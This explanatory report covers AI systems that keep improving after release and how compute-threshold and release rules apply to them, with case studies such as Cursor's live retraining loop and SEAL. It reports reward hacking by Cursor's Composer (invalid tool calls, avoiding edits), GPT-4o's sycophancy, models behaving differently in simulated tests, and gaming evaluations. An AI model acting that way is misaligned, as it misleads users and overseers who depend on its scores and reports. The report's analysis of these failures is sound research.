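# AI systems that keep improving after release, and rules written around training runs

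## Why AI rules attach to training runs and releases

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large set of numbers, which its developer computes in a long training run before anyone uses the model. Under laws for the most advanced models, some duties begin when the computation used to build a model passes a set amount, called a compute threshold. Others come from release rules, which apply when a developer makes a new or substantially changed model available. Both kinds of rule tie duties to a particular moment, on the assumption that the model has most of its abilities by then.

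Some systems keep improving after release. A developer may continue making small changes to the model's weights, or may leave the weights unchanged and give the system better tools and notes from earlier tasks. Each gain can be too small to look like a new model, but many gains can add up to the equivalent of one.

### Weights, training and FLOP

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine its outputs. To train a model, the developer feeds it examples, measures how far its output misses, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across trillions of fragments of text. A training run is a planned, bounded period of this computation. For a language model, the first and largest run is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment in an enormous and varied collection of writing. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller,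 chosen set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Along the way, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can test, deploy or further train any of them. When people use the finished model, a stage called inference, it computes answers from its weights without changing them.

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the speed at which they are performed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, it completes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, which about 53,000 such chips would reach in a week. A real run would need more chips or more time, because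 chips typically reach only 20 to 60% of their rated speed when training language models, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre.

### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

A language model usually goes through four steps: training, freezing, evaluation and deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) identifies freezing as the step that people overlook. The developer stops changing the weights, testers examine that fixed version, and the same version goes into service. Conversations with users do not change its weights. To use customers' feedback, the developer collects it, trains a new version, tests that version and replaces the old one.

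Because the weights stay fixed, a test made before release can stay valid afterward. Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a model could give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon. Specialists give it increasingly sophisticated requests, measure how much dangerous information it returns, and write a report. If the developer then releases exactly those weights, the report still describes the model the public is using six months later. The report goes out of date when the developer replaces the model, and everyone involved can in principle know when that happens.

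Freezing a model guarantees only that the released model is the one that was tested, not that the test was good. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, notes that it is far easier to show that a model has an ability than to prove that it lacks one, and that better prompting may bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. Outsiders also have to take the freeze partly on trust because companies disclose little about how often they update the models behind their products, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concedes.

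Release rules rely on the same arrangement. Wilf-Townsend (2025) observes in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that some approaches to regulation treat a model as a finished product with fixed capacities. Under these approaches, an audit can establish what the model can do before it reaches the market, and the company that built it is the obvious party to hold responsible because it has the expertise and the control.

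### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Most AI models pose no large-scale danger, so a law aimed at the few that might needs a way to identify them. Lawmakers chose training compute because of what researchers call scaling laws. As developers increase a model's computation, data and weights, its prediction errors fall fairly steadily, and its practical abilities tend to rise, though less smoothly. More capable models can do more harm in the wrong hands, and more people come to depend on them.

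Many other things correlate with ability, but compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. Each weight in a language model takes part in about two operations when the model processes a fragment of text, and in about four more when the training procedure works backwards to correct the error, so total compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of fragments. For Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights and some 15.6 trillion fragments of training text, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). Erben and colleagues compared that figure with a detailed calculation and found a difference of about 6%. They think a developer would normally know one to three weeks before pre-training begins that a model will pass a threshold, because such expensive training runs are planned in advance.

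An inspector can check the figure afterwards by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed the chips achieved. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they hold much of the evidence and can supply it without revealing the model's design or data. The two methods typically agree to within a factor of two, which is close enough for thresholds set a factor of ten apart. Finding an undeclared run is harder, and Erben and colleagues doubt that regulators could do it comprehensively without new legal powers or international agreements.

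Compute thresholds also single out a small number of rich developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million at 10²⁶, on optimistic assumptions and excluding staff and failed experiments. University groups and small firms rarely spend that much on one model. In about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, counted 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from roughly a dozen developers. A fixed threshold covers more models as chips become cheaper and budgets grow. The first model that Epoch estimated to be above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, and Epoch extrapolated from the trend that there would be around 30 by the start of 2027.

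Testing directly for dangerous abilities is closer to what lawmakers care about than measuring compute, but tests come late, after the expensive part of the work is over. There is also no standard way to run them, two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer could train a model to produce a convenient result on a known test. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore treats a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with tests to follow. Heim and Koessler took the same view. They called compute a very crude proxy because it correlates with prediction error, error with ability, and ability with risk, but none of those links is tight. They considered it fit for deciding which models to examine, but generally unfit for deciding what safeguards each one needs.

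The measure has considerable known weaknesses. Better methods let developers reach the same performance with less computation, and according to research cited in the Institute's article, the gain is equivalent to doubling the available computation every nine months. Some dangerous models are also small, such as MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When researchers used it to search for poisons, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

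In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended leaving fine-tuning out when counting a model's training compute. They reasoned that the scaling laws described only pre-training, that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation, and that recounting for every fine-tuned version would burden many companies for little gain in accuracy. They knew that enhancements after pre-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, so they recommended repeating the ability tests periodically, and whenever an enhanced version amounted to a new family of models.

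That advice was sensible for the models of the time. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind staff, estimates that pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its Act. The balance then shifted towards reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition before this stage and 71% after it, and the stage used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while answering as the factors that have grown in importance alongside pre-training.

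Heim's position also changed. The 2025 study by Erben and colleagues, which Heim co-authored, recommends counting by default all computation that directly updates the deployed model's weights. It would still let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. An allowance of that size makes sense if ability rises roughly in line with computation, but the R1-Zero result suggests that ability can rise much faster.

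### Three ways for a system to improve

If ability grows in many small steps, at which step does a rule take effect? The answer depends on what changes.

Lawmakers wrote these rules with large new training runs in mind. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, far above the EU's threshold and also above the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked. The developer of a model this large knows in advance that the model will cross a threshold, and the release has a name and a date, so compute thresholds and release rules both have something definite to apply to.

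Rules tied to training runs and releases are harder to apply to many small weight updates. Wilf-Townsend reports that the coding-assistant company Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day. No single update resembles a launch. The example illustrates a method rather than a present danger, because Tab is a specialised product and, at the end of 2025, Wilf-Townsend knew of no laboratory that had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use.

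Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of Llama 3.1's fine-tuning took about 1% of the computation of its pre-training. A hundred more rounds of that size would nearly double the total, though each would be small. A law that adds up computation could cover the total, and the EU's Act does include fine-tuning before deployment in its count. But a model crosses a threshold only once, and Llama 3.1 was above 10²⁵ FLOP before any such additions. Whether anyone has to reassess the model after more training therefore depends on the other duties in the law.

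In the third case, the weights do not change. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to external tools and databases. Epoch AI describes the result as a far more capable coding assistant and attributes the gain to design and integration rather than more training. Similarly, products with memory features store information about a user and supply it to the model in later sessions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) adds repeated sampling, in which the system makes many attempts at one problem, and longer reasoning before each answer. All of this is inference, so it adds nothing to training compute, and a checkpoint from before the improvement would be identical to one from after it.

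A product can improve gradually through both its memory and its weights in the same week, and users may be unable to tell which changed. The difference matters a lot to anyone who has to correct a fault. An operator can delete a harmful document from the system's memory, but according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

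Gradual improvement weakens compute thresholds more if it replaces large training runs than if it adds to them. If the strongest abilities keep appearing first in the most expensive models, as Epoch AI expects, regulators can still use a threshold to identify the right companies, and the gains it misses will mostly be improvements to models they are already watching. Erben and colleagues worried that developers might instead keep one base model for years and improve it through cheap later training. They judged that this would make compute-based rules completely ineffective, but in 2025 they saw no sign of it, since spending on large runs was still rising.

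A ban on large training runs does not stop a permitted system from improving in small increments until it passes the level of ability that the ban was meant to prevent. This matters most to those who want to prohibit AI above such a level. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and no model that developers can train below the threshold becomes dangerous.

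## Frequent small updates to a model's weights

Cursor, which updates its Tab model several times a day, also frequently updates a much larger model called Composer. Composer carries out a programmer's instructions by reading the relevant files, running commands and editing the code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor retrains Composer on users' reactions and releases an improved version as often as every five hours. RL stands for reinforcement learning, and "real-time" is the company's label for doing it with live users.

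### Cursor's five-hour loop

Developers normally train coding models in simulated environments, where the model works on a copy of a software project and a program scores the result. The computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions is much harder, so a model can do well in training and still disappoint its users. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can also sometimes detect that an environment is simulated and then behave differently than it would in production. Training on sessions with real users avoids both problems.

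Each cycle starts with the checkpoint that users already have. Cursor's software records what they do with the model's output, and the company collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) from those sessions. It turns the users' responses into rewards, numbers that rate the model's work. A training program then calculates how to adjust all the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Before deployment, Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including an in-house benchmark called CursorBench, to check whether it has become significantly worse at anything. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one and the next cycle begins.

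At that pace, Cursor could ship nearly five versions a day, or about 1,750 in a year without interruptions. Composer's full weights take up about a terabyte, but a training step changes only some of them, according to Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies part of the computing infrastructure. The system therefore sends its servers only the differences, which can be 20 times smaller than the full model. Each server pauses for about 30 seconds to swap the weights. The companies developed this method for Composer's main training, and Cursor also uses it for the live loop.

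Keeping the cycle short helps because reinforcement learning works best "on-policy", on data from the same version of the model that it is adjusting. Once the weights change, training on sessions from the previous version raises the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor needs a large batch of sessions for each update to see any progress, because users' reactions are a noisy signal.

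For Composer 1.5, Cursor measured the effect with A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. With the retrained model, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and they concern how well the model suits its users, not whether it can solve problems it previously could not. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of updates behind the figures, so nobody outside the company can calculate the gain per update or tell whether it was shrinking.

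Composer's bigger advances came from ordinary, planned training. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model with a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. It trained the model further on code, at close to the scale of pre-training, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Cursor attributes the improvement to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods. The live loop runs alongside this training, and Cursor still says on its product page that it ships an improved checkpoint several times a day.

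Cassano calls the live loop "pretty inefficient" at present. In a simulation, the developer can have a model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, which gives a precise signal. With a real user, the model gets one attempt per request, and a bad attempt wastes the user's time. The loop also cannot train a model from scratch, because people will not use a poor model long enough to generate feedback. For now it refines a model that large training runs have already made good, so it depends on the kind of run that compute thresholds were designed to cover.

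### How user rewards go wrong

Cassano says that Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or unhappy with a piece of work, but declined to describe Composer's reward signal. The company has published more about its earlier Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and each cycle of deploying a checkpoint and collecting data from it took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the user will accept is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

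0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only if *p* is above 25%. A model trained to maximise the reward will therefore stay silent unless it estimates more than a 25% chance of acceptance, although nobody programmed that rule directly.

The retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions was therefore almost the same as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the benefit came from cutting unwanted suggestions, which the reward was designed to encourage.

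Composer's rewards twice had effects that Cursor did not want. Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. A failed attempt therefore went unpenalized if it included an invalid call, and Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalized for code it never wrote. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

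Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Jackson and colleagues think live training makes reward hacking more likely, because the model can find something to exploit in every part of the data pipeline, but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to finish will object. Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward accurately measures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

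That condition can fail when an undesirable change pleases people. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, but withdrew the update after users complained that the model had become excessively flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company had used reactions such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down in training, which weakened the influence of its other reward signals, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Before launch, some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in A/B tests liked it, and those results persuaded OpenAI to release it.

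Meta relied less on such signals when it trained the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report that data on user behaviour stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. They took their main reward from trained annotators, who compared pairs of responses. They also tried several signals from users, including emoji reactions and written feedback, but kept only whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes and whether the user gave a thumbs-up. They used these two signals only to select training examples.

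Meta's loop was much slower than Cursor's, but it ran for longer and better shows how small updates add up. Starting from Llama 3.1, the team produced 15 successive versions, each aiming for a small improvement. It kept the first seven internal and released the other eight to the public from July 2024. In week-long A/B tests, seven of those eight increased both the breadth and the depth of users' engagement, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. Over the project, the models' rate of following instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, while violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Engagement measures how much people use a product, though, and these results provide little evidence about whether the same process would produce dangerous abilities.

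### Training on data the model produces itself

A model can write its own training data, so an update loop can run without waiting for users. The model generates candidate data, a test filters out what does not help, and training on the remainder changes the weights. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. The filter matters most, because without it the model would also train on its mistakes.

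In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) describe a system of this kind called SEAL. In one experiment, they gave a model with 7 billion weights a short passage and had it write several lists of the passage's implications. For each list, they trained a copy of the model on the passage and the list, then asked the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. They then trained the original model to write more lists like the ones that led to the best answers.

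| What the model trained on | Correct answers after one passage | Correct answers after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The small model gained little from training on the raw passage but a lot from training on its content restated in other forms. After two rounds of practice, it wrote better training data for itself than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 did. Further rounds brought diminishing returns.

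In a second experiment, the team used abstract puzzles that come with a few worked examples. The model had to choose how to vary the examples (by rotating or resizing them, for instance) and how to set up its own training, including how large each adjustment to the weights should be. After practice in making these choices, the model produced a correct solution in 72.5% of its attempts, compared with 20% without that practice and 0% when its weights were left unchanged. The test used only eight puzzles with five attempts each, so 72.5% represents 29 successes out of 40. The team had also selected puzzles that the model could solve with the best known settings. Using those settings, which people had designed, it solved all eight.

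Later work has widened what the model can choose. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system plans to modify itself. That could include code that collects new data or rebuilds the software around the model, but both SEAL and this follow-up restrict the model to writing training data and choosing training settings. A fixed procedure then updates the weights. *SOLAR* (2026) has the model propose entire adaptation strategies and reinforces those that improve its performance on the task.

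All this still depends on something outside the model to check the result. SEAL needed a set of questions and correct answers for every passage, and most text does not come with one. Checking was also slow, since each candidate required training and testing a separate version of the model, which took 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages and five candidates each would take two to three hours if the candidates ran one at a time. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions. That would remove the need for an answer key, but a model that grades its own work can improve only as far as its judgement allows, which is a problem they identify in earlier methods.

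Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to the approach more broadly. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, the co-founder of his new company Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any learning system or simulator, so whatever such a system knows is an approximation that it has to keep correcting through its own experience. Zweiger and colleagues, by contrast, cite a projection that the largest models will have used up all public human-written text by 2028, and argue that progress will then depend on models generating useful training data.

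The objection applies most strongly to a closed loop, in which a model generates both the exercises and the answers. In SEAL, the passages and correct answers came from people, and the model contributed only a better way of learning from them, so the loop was not closed in that sense. Cursor's loop is even closer to what Sutton wants because its data comes from real sessions.

### Training while the system works

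SEAL trains a temporary copy of a model on a single passage or puzzle. This is a form of test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights in response to the input it is working on. Most such methods discard the changes when the task ends. If the system keeps them, each task can slightly change the model used for the next.

The Apple study *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) measured what happens when the changes persist. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks in four settings: repairing one software library, managing files, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and correcting faulty queries to one database. Within each setting, the model worked through the tasks one at a time in random order. It attempted each task 16 times in parallel, and the researchers scored those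 attempts before it learned from them, so any rise in the score had to come from earlier tasks. The training method then compared the 16 results and reinforced what the better-than-average attempts had done.

Without any learning, the model succeeded in 28.8% of attempts. Placing records of earlier attempts in its input, with the weights frozen, raised this to 49.4%, and adding weight updates raised it to 51.6%. Weight updates alone helped less than records alone. However, with records alone, the model often skipped inspecting the current task or checking its answer, and weight updates helped restore those steps.

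Results may differ on other tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that an earlier comparison, which used *CLaaS* (2026), found that weight updates worked better than examples in the input when the task was to follow instructions under adversarial pressure. CLaaS runs behind the ordinary interface through which an application calls a model. It collects sessions as people use the application and trains the model in the background, so an operator could add continual weight updates to an existing product without rebuilding it.

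### What limits accumulation

A loop that improves a model once will not necessarily keep improving it. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages older abilities. This happens because many tasks rely on the same weights, so an adjustment that helps with one task can worsen performance on others. When Zweiger and colleagues had SEAL learn a series of passages one at a time, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, though its performance never collapsed completely.

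How much a model forgets depends heavily on the training method. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured forgetting as backward transfer, the average change in scores on earlier tasks after training on later ones. In the hardest test, on a model with 7 billion weights, supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers, gave a score of −13.93. Mixing in some of the earlier tasks, with answers the model itself had produced, improved the score to −0.65 with a replay budget of 10% and to −2.29 with a budget of 1%.

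Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, using models from two families. Models trained with reinforcement learning did as well or better on the new task and lost less of their earlier ability. The paper attributes the advantage to on-policy data, which is output from the model being trained. Training on this data mostly raises the probability of things the model already does some of the time. Supervised examples may contain text the model would almost never write, and learning to write it takes a larger change.

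*RL's Razor* (2025) measured that change in dozens of models trained under various settings, calculating how far each one's output probabilities had moved from the original model's. The size of the shift predicted how much the model forgot, and reinforcement learning reached a given accuracy on the new task with a much smaller shift than supervised training did. Cursor uses reinforcement learning on data from the current checkpoint, the combination that these studies found to cause the least forgetting. Forgetting therefore limits this kind of repeated updating less than older research on supervised training would suggest.

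*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result at a much larger scale. The information company Thomson Reuters retrained an openly available model with 397 billion weights for legal, tax and journalistic work. The company calls this continual learning, but the weights changed in planned stages before release, not during live use. The model's average score across all benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5, with gains in areas the team had not targeted. Some abilities declined, including coding, where the score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The final training run cost under $450,000, but the whole programme, including staff and reusable research, cost about $40 million.

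A network can also lose plasticity, its capacity to learn new things. In a live loop, the model would then keep its old abilities, but each further update would achieve less. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) gives a reason to expect some such limit. The parts of a network depend on one another's internal signals. If one part changes the signal it uses for danger while another still responds to the old signal, the connection between them breaks. Freezing the shared signals prevents this, but then everything the network learns later has to fit them. Baseten concludes that continual learning gets more expensive the more general a model is, and that many narrow models will win out over a few general ones.

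Baseten sells the infrastructure for running many specialised models, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The Thomson result also counts against the strong form of the argument, because it involved a general model that improved across a wide range of subjects with little forgetting. In robotics, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that large pre-trained models which turn images and instructions into movements could learn one task after another through reinforcement learning, forgetting little and remaining well able to learn new tasks. Removing any of the ingredients, including the large pre-trained model and the reinforcement learning, brought the forgetting back. Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his own research.

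None of these experiments ran nearly as long as a loop like Cursor's could. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model on feedback from simulated users, then ran the new version on further tasks and trained it again on that feedback. The model improved in both rounds with every method tested, but two rounds are too few to show whether a fiftieth would still help. Meta's 15 versions are better evidence, but each step took weeks or months of work with fresh data from annotators. A live loop running for a year would make many more updates, with much less human attention to each.

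Faulty rewards may limit frequent updates more than forgetting does. Better training methods can reduce forgetting, and a developer can detect much of it by repeating old tests. A reward that differs slightly from what people want is harder to notice because the score keeps rising. Each update then pushes the model further in the wrong direction until somebody spots the effect by other means, as Cursor did with Composer's editing rate.

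### One shared model or a copy for each customer

Composer is a shared model, so except during A/B tests, an update based on some programmers' sessions reaches all of them, along with any fault in it. Cursor is also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations or types of work. A provider that does this has many parallel sequences of checkpoints to test, each shaped by a different customer's data, instead of a single sequence.

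Cost is a reason to expect relatively few separate full copies of a model's weights. A server has to read the weights from memory to produce each token, but it can use a single reading for thousands of conversations at once. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 makes full use of its chips only when generating more than 2,400 sequences at once. A large company with many employees and automated agents could reach that number with its own set of weights, but an individual could not, and might need over 100 times as much computing power per answer as someone using a shared model.

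Patel's figures are rough and apply to customers who need a complete set of updated weights. A provider can avoid most of the penalty by using an adapter, a small set of additional weights attached to a fixed, shared model. SEAL's experiments and the Apple study changed only adapters. If an adapter can hold what a customer's system needs to learn, personal versions are already affordable. If it can't, mostly big organisations will have separately updated models.

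Providers could also combine what the separate copies learn. Patel thinks merging the copies into one main model is technically harder than updating each one individually, but expects researchers to solve the problem. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a simpler method, in which customers' systems record ordinary use and the provider trains the model on those records without needing access to the systems. Either way, one customer's gains would reach the others, and a shared model could improve much faster than it would from any single customer's experience.

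### What the leading laboratories do

The companies with the most capable general-purpose models have not described anything like Cursor's loop. In early 2026 they still froze a model's weights on deployment, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Freezing protects the model, because if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training eventually.

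A product can still change when the weights of each released version are frozen. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it a year earlier. For each update, the company tested many small adjustments to the training process separately, combined them into a single new model and evaluated it before release. These updates changed the model's weights substantially through additional training that drew partly on users' reactions. This is also a loop, but each cycle takes months instead of hours and includes a fuller evaluation.

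As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not said publicly that they continuously update a general-purpose model's weights from live use. They also published little about how much customers' sessions contributed to each new checkpoint. Cursor's method works in a specialised product, but outsiders did not know how close the largest developers were to using it.

Patel expects competition to push laboratories towards models that learn from use. If models learned mainly this way, a company that held back its best model would miss out on experience that its rivals' models were gaining. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June. In that case, such a delay would mean four months of lost learning. Patel also predicts that laboratories will subsidise customers who let models train on their work, and may refuse their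 best models to those who don't.

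## Improvement through stored memory, with the weights unchanged

In the Apple study, most of the model's improvement came from records of its earlier attempts, and weight updates added little. Such records are a form of external memory, which consists of notes, examples or programs that a system stores outside the weights and gives to the model in later tasks.

Programmers already use simple versions of stored memory with AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them carry out tasks step by step. Coding agents keep insights from earlier sessions in text files with names like CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts about AI safety, counts these files as an early form of continual learning because they carry changes from one session into the next.

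### How an agent learns without training

The agent attempts a task while the software around it logs its actions and their results. The agent then writes to its memory. It can keep the whole log as an example, condense it into a short lesson, or save a program that worked for reuse. Researchers call a collection of such programs or written procedures a skill library. When a new task arrives, the software searches the memory for relevant entries and adds them to the model's input. Afterwards, the agent can correct entries that misled it and delete outdated ones.

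A method called ReasoningBank automates most of this. In the version that Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested for *Routed Continual Learning*, the model judges after each task whether it succeeded, then writes at most three lessons about what to do or avoid. Before a later task, the system finds the most similar earlier request and gives the model the lessons from it.

Most systems have to select entries because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and often uses long inputs less well than short ones. A useful entry can therefore drop so far down the search results that the agent no longer retrieves it, even though it is still in the store. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this functional forgetting.

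### One agent through three tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that shows each of these steps. An agent has to answer 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews whose tables and columns have deliberately obscure names. It may send up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. The specific questions and query counts below are invented for illustration.

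Suppose the first question is how many verified buyers reviewed electronics costing more than $50. The agent lacks two facts: the column "vrf" marks verified buyers, and this database gives electronics prices in cents and all other prices in dollars. It needs 12 queries to find them, so it scores 0.2. It then writes both facts to its memory.

A few questions later, the agent has to find the average price of the electronics that verified buyers reviewed. The software retrieves the note, and the agent goes straight to the right columns. It needs only three queries and scores 0.8, with the same weights as before.

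Halfway through the test, the database changes. Tables have new names and some columns have a new format, so the agent's next query, based on its old note, fails. A good agent will inspect the new layout, answer the question and replace the note. If that takes eight queries, the agent scores 0.47, and the next question should take fewer queries again. Asawa and colleagues found that real agents often failed at this step and kept relying on early, incorrect conclusions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

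### How researchers measure the gain

A high score may only mean that the model was already good or that the question was easy. Asawa and colleagues therefore run the system on every question twice, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start. The gain is the difference between the two scores. If a fresh agent would have scored 0.2 on the second question above, memory produced a gain of 0.6.

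To compare different kinds of task, they divide the average gain by the most that the system could have gained:

normalized gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

An agent that averages 0.2 without memory and 0.6 with it, where the maximum is 1, has achieved half of the possible improvement.

The benchmark has six tasks, each a sequence of between 12 and 120 related problems. Besides the database, they cover software repair, sales forecasting, disease studies, radio monitoring and poker against opponents with fixed habits. These are some of the results:

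| Form of memory | Model | Normalized gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history kept in the input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code's own history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 (extracts and retrieves facts) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history kept in the input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
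| ACE (a growing playbook of advice) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The simplest method, keeping everything in the input, did at least as well as the purpose-built memory systems. The margins of error are several percentage points, so the ranking of the top few systems is unreliable. Gains varied greatly between tasks. The top-ranked system clearly learned to forecast sales and monitor radio signals, but hardly improved at poker, software repair or the disease studies.

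An agent that learns continually needs both stability, the ability to keep using what still holds, and plasticity, the ability to adapt to new information. The benchmark measures each by tracking the agent's gains after a task's conditions change, such as when the database gets its new layout. On the first problem after a change, the agent has only older experience to use, so its gain there measures stability. Plasticity is measured by the gain on the problems that follow. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad showed the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with a full history showed almost no stability, so it had to relearn nearly everything after each change.

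Philip and colleagues later found two faults in the benchmark's first release. In the software task, agents could look up the project's later history, which contained the fixes they were supposed to write. In the sales task, files an agent saved were still available on the next problem, which gave every system a second memory besides the one under test. The original figures for those two tasks are therefore less reliable than the rest.

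### Keeping unrelated experience apart

An agent's gains also depend on how much of its earlier work it can reuse. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of task sequence. "Compositional" sequences are designed so that solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks are useful in later ones, while "naive" sequences don't guarantee this. Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro*, a table of results from the benchmark, lists a plain agent at 44.8% on coding tasks. The team's own memory method, MemProbe, stores past interactions, insights and skills, and filters out experience that looks unreliable. It reached 66.7% in a compositional sequence. In a naive sequence, a method that saves reusable workflows scored 44.5%, slightly below the plain agent.

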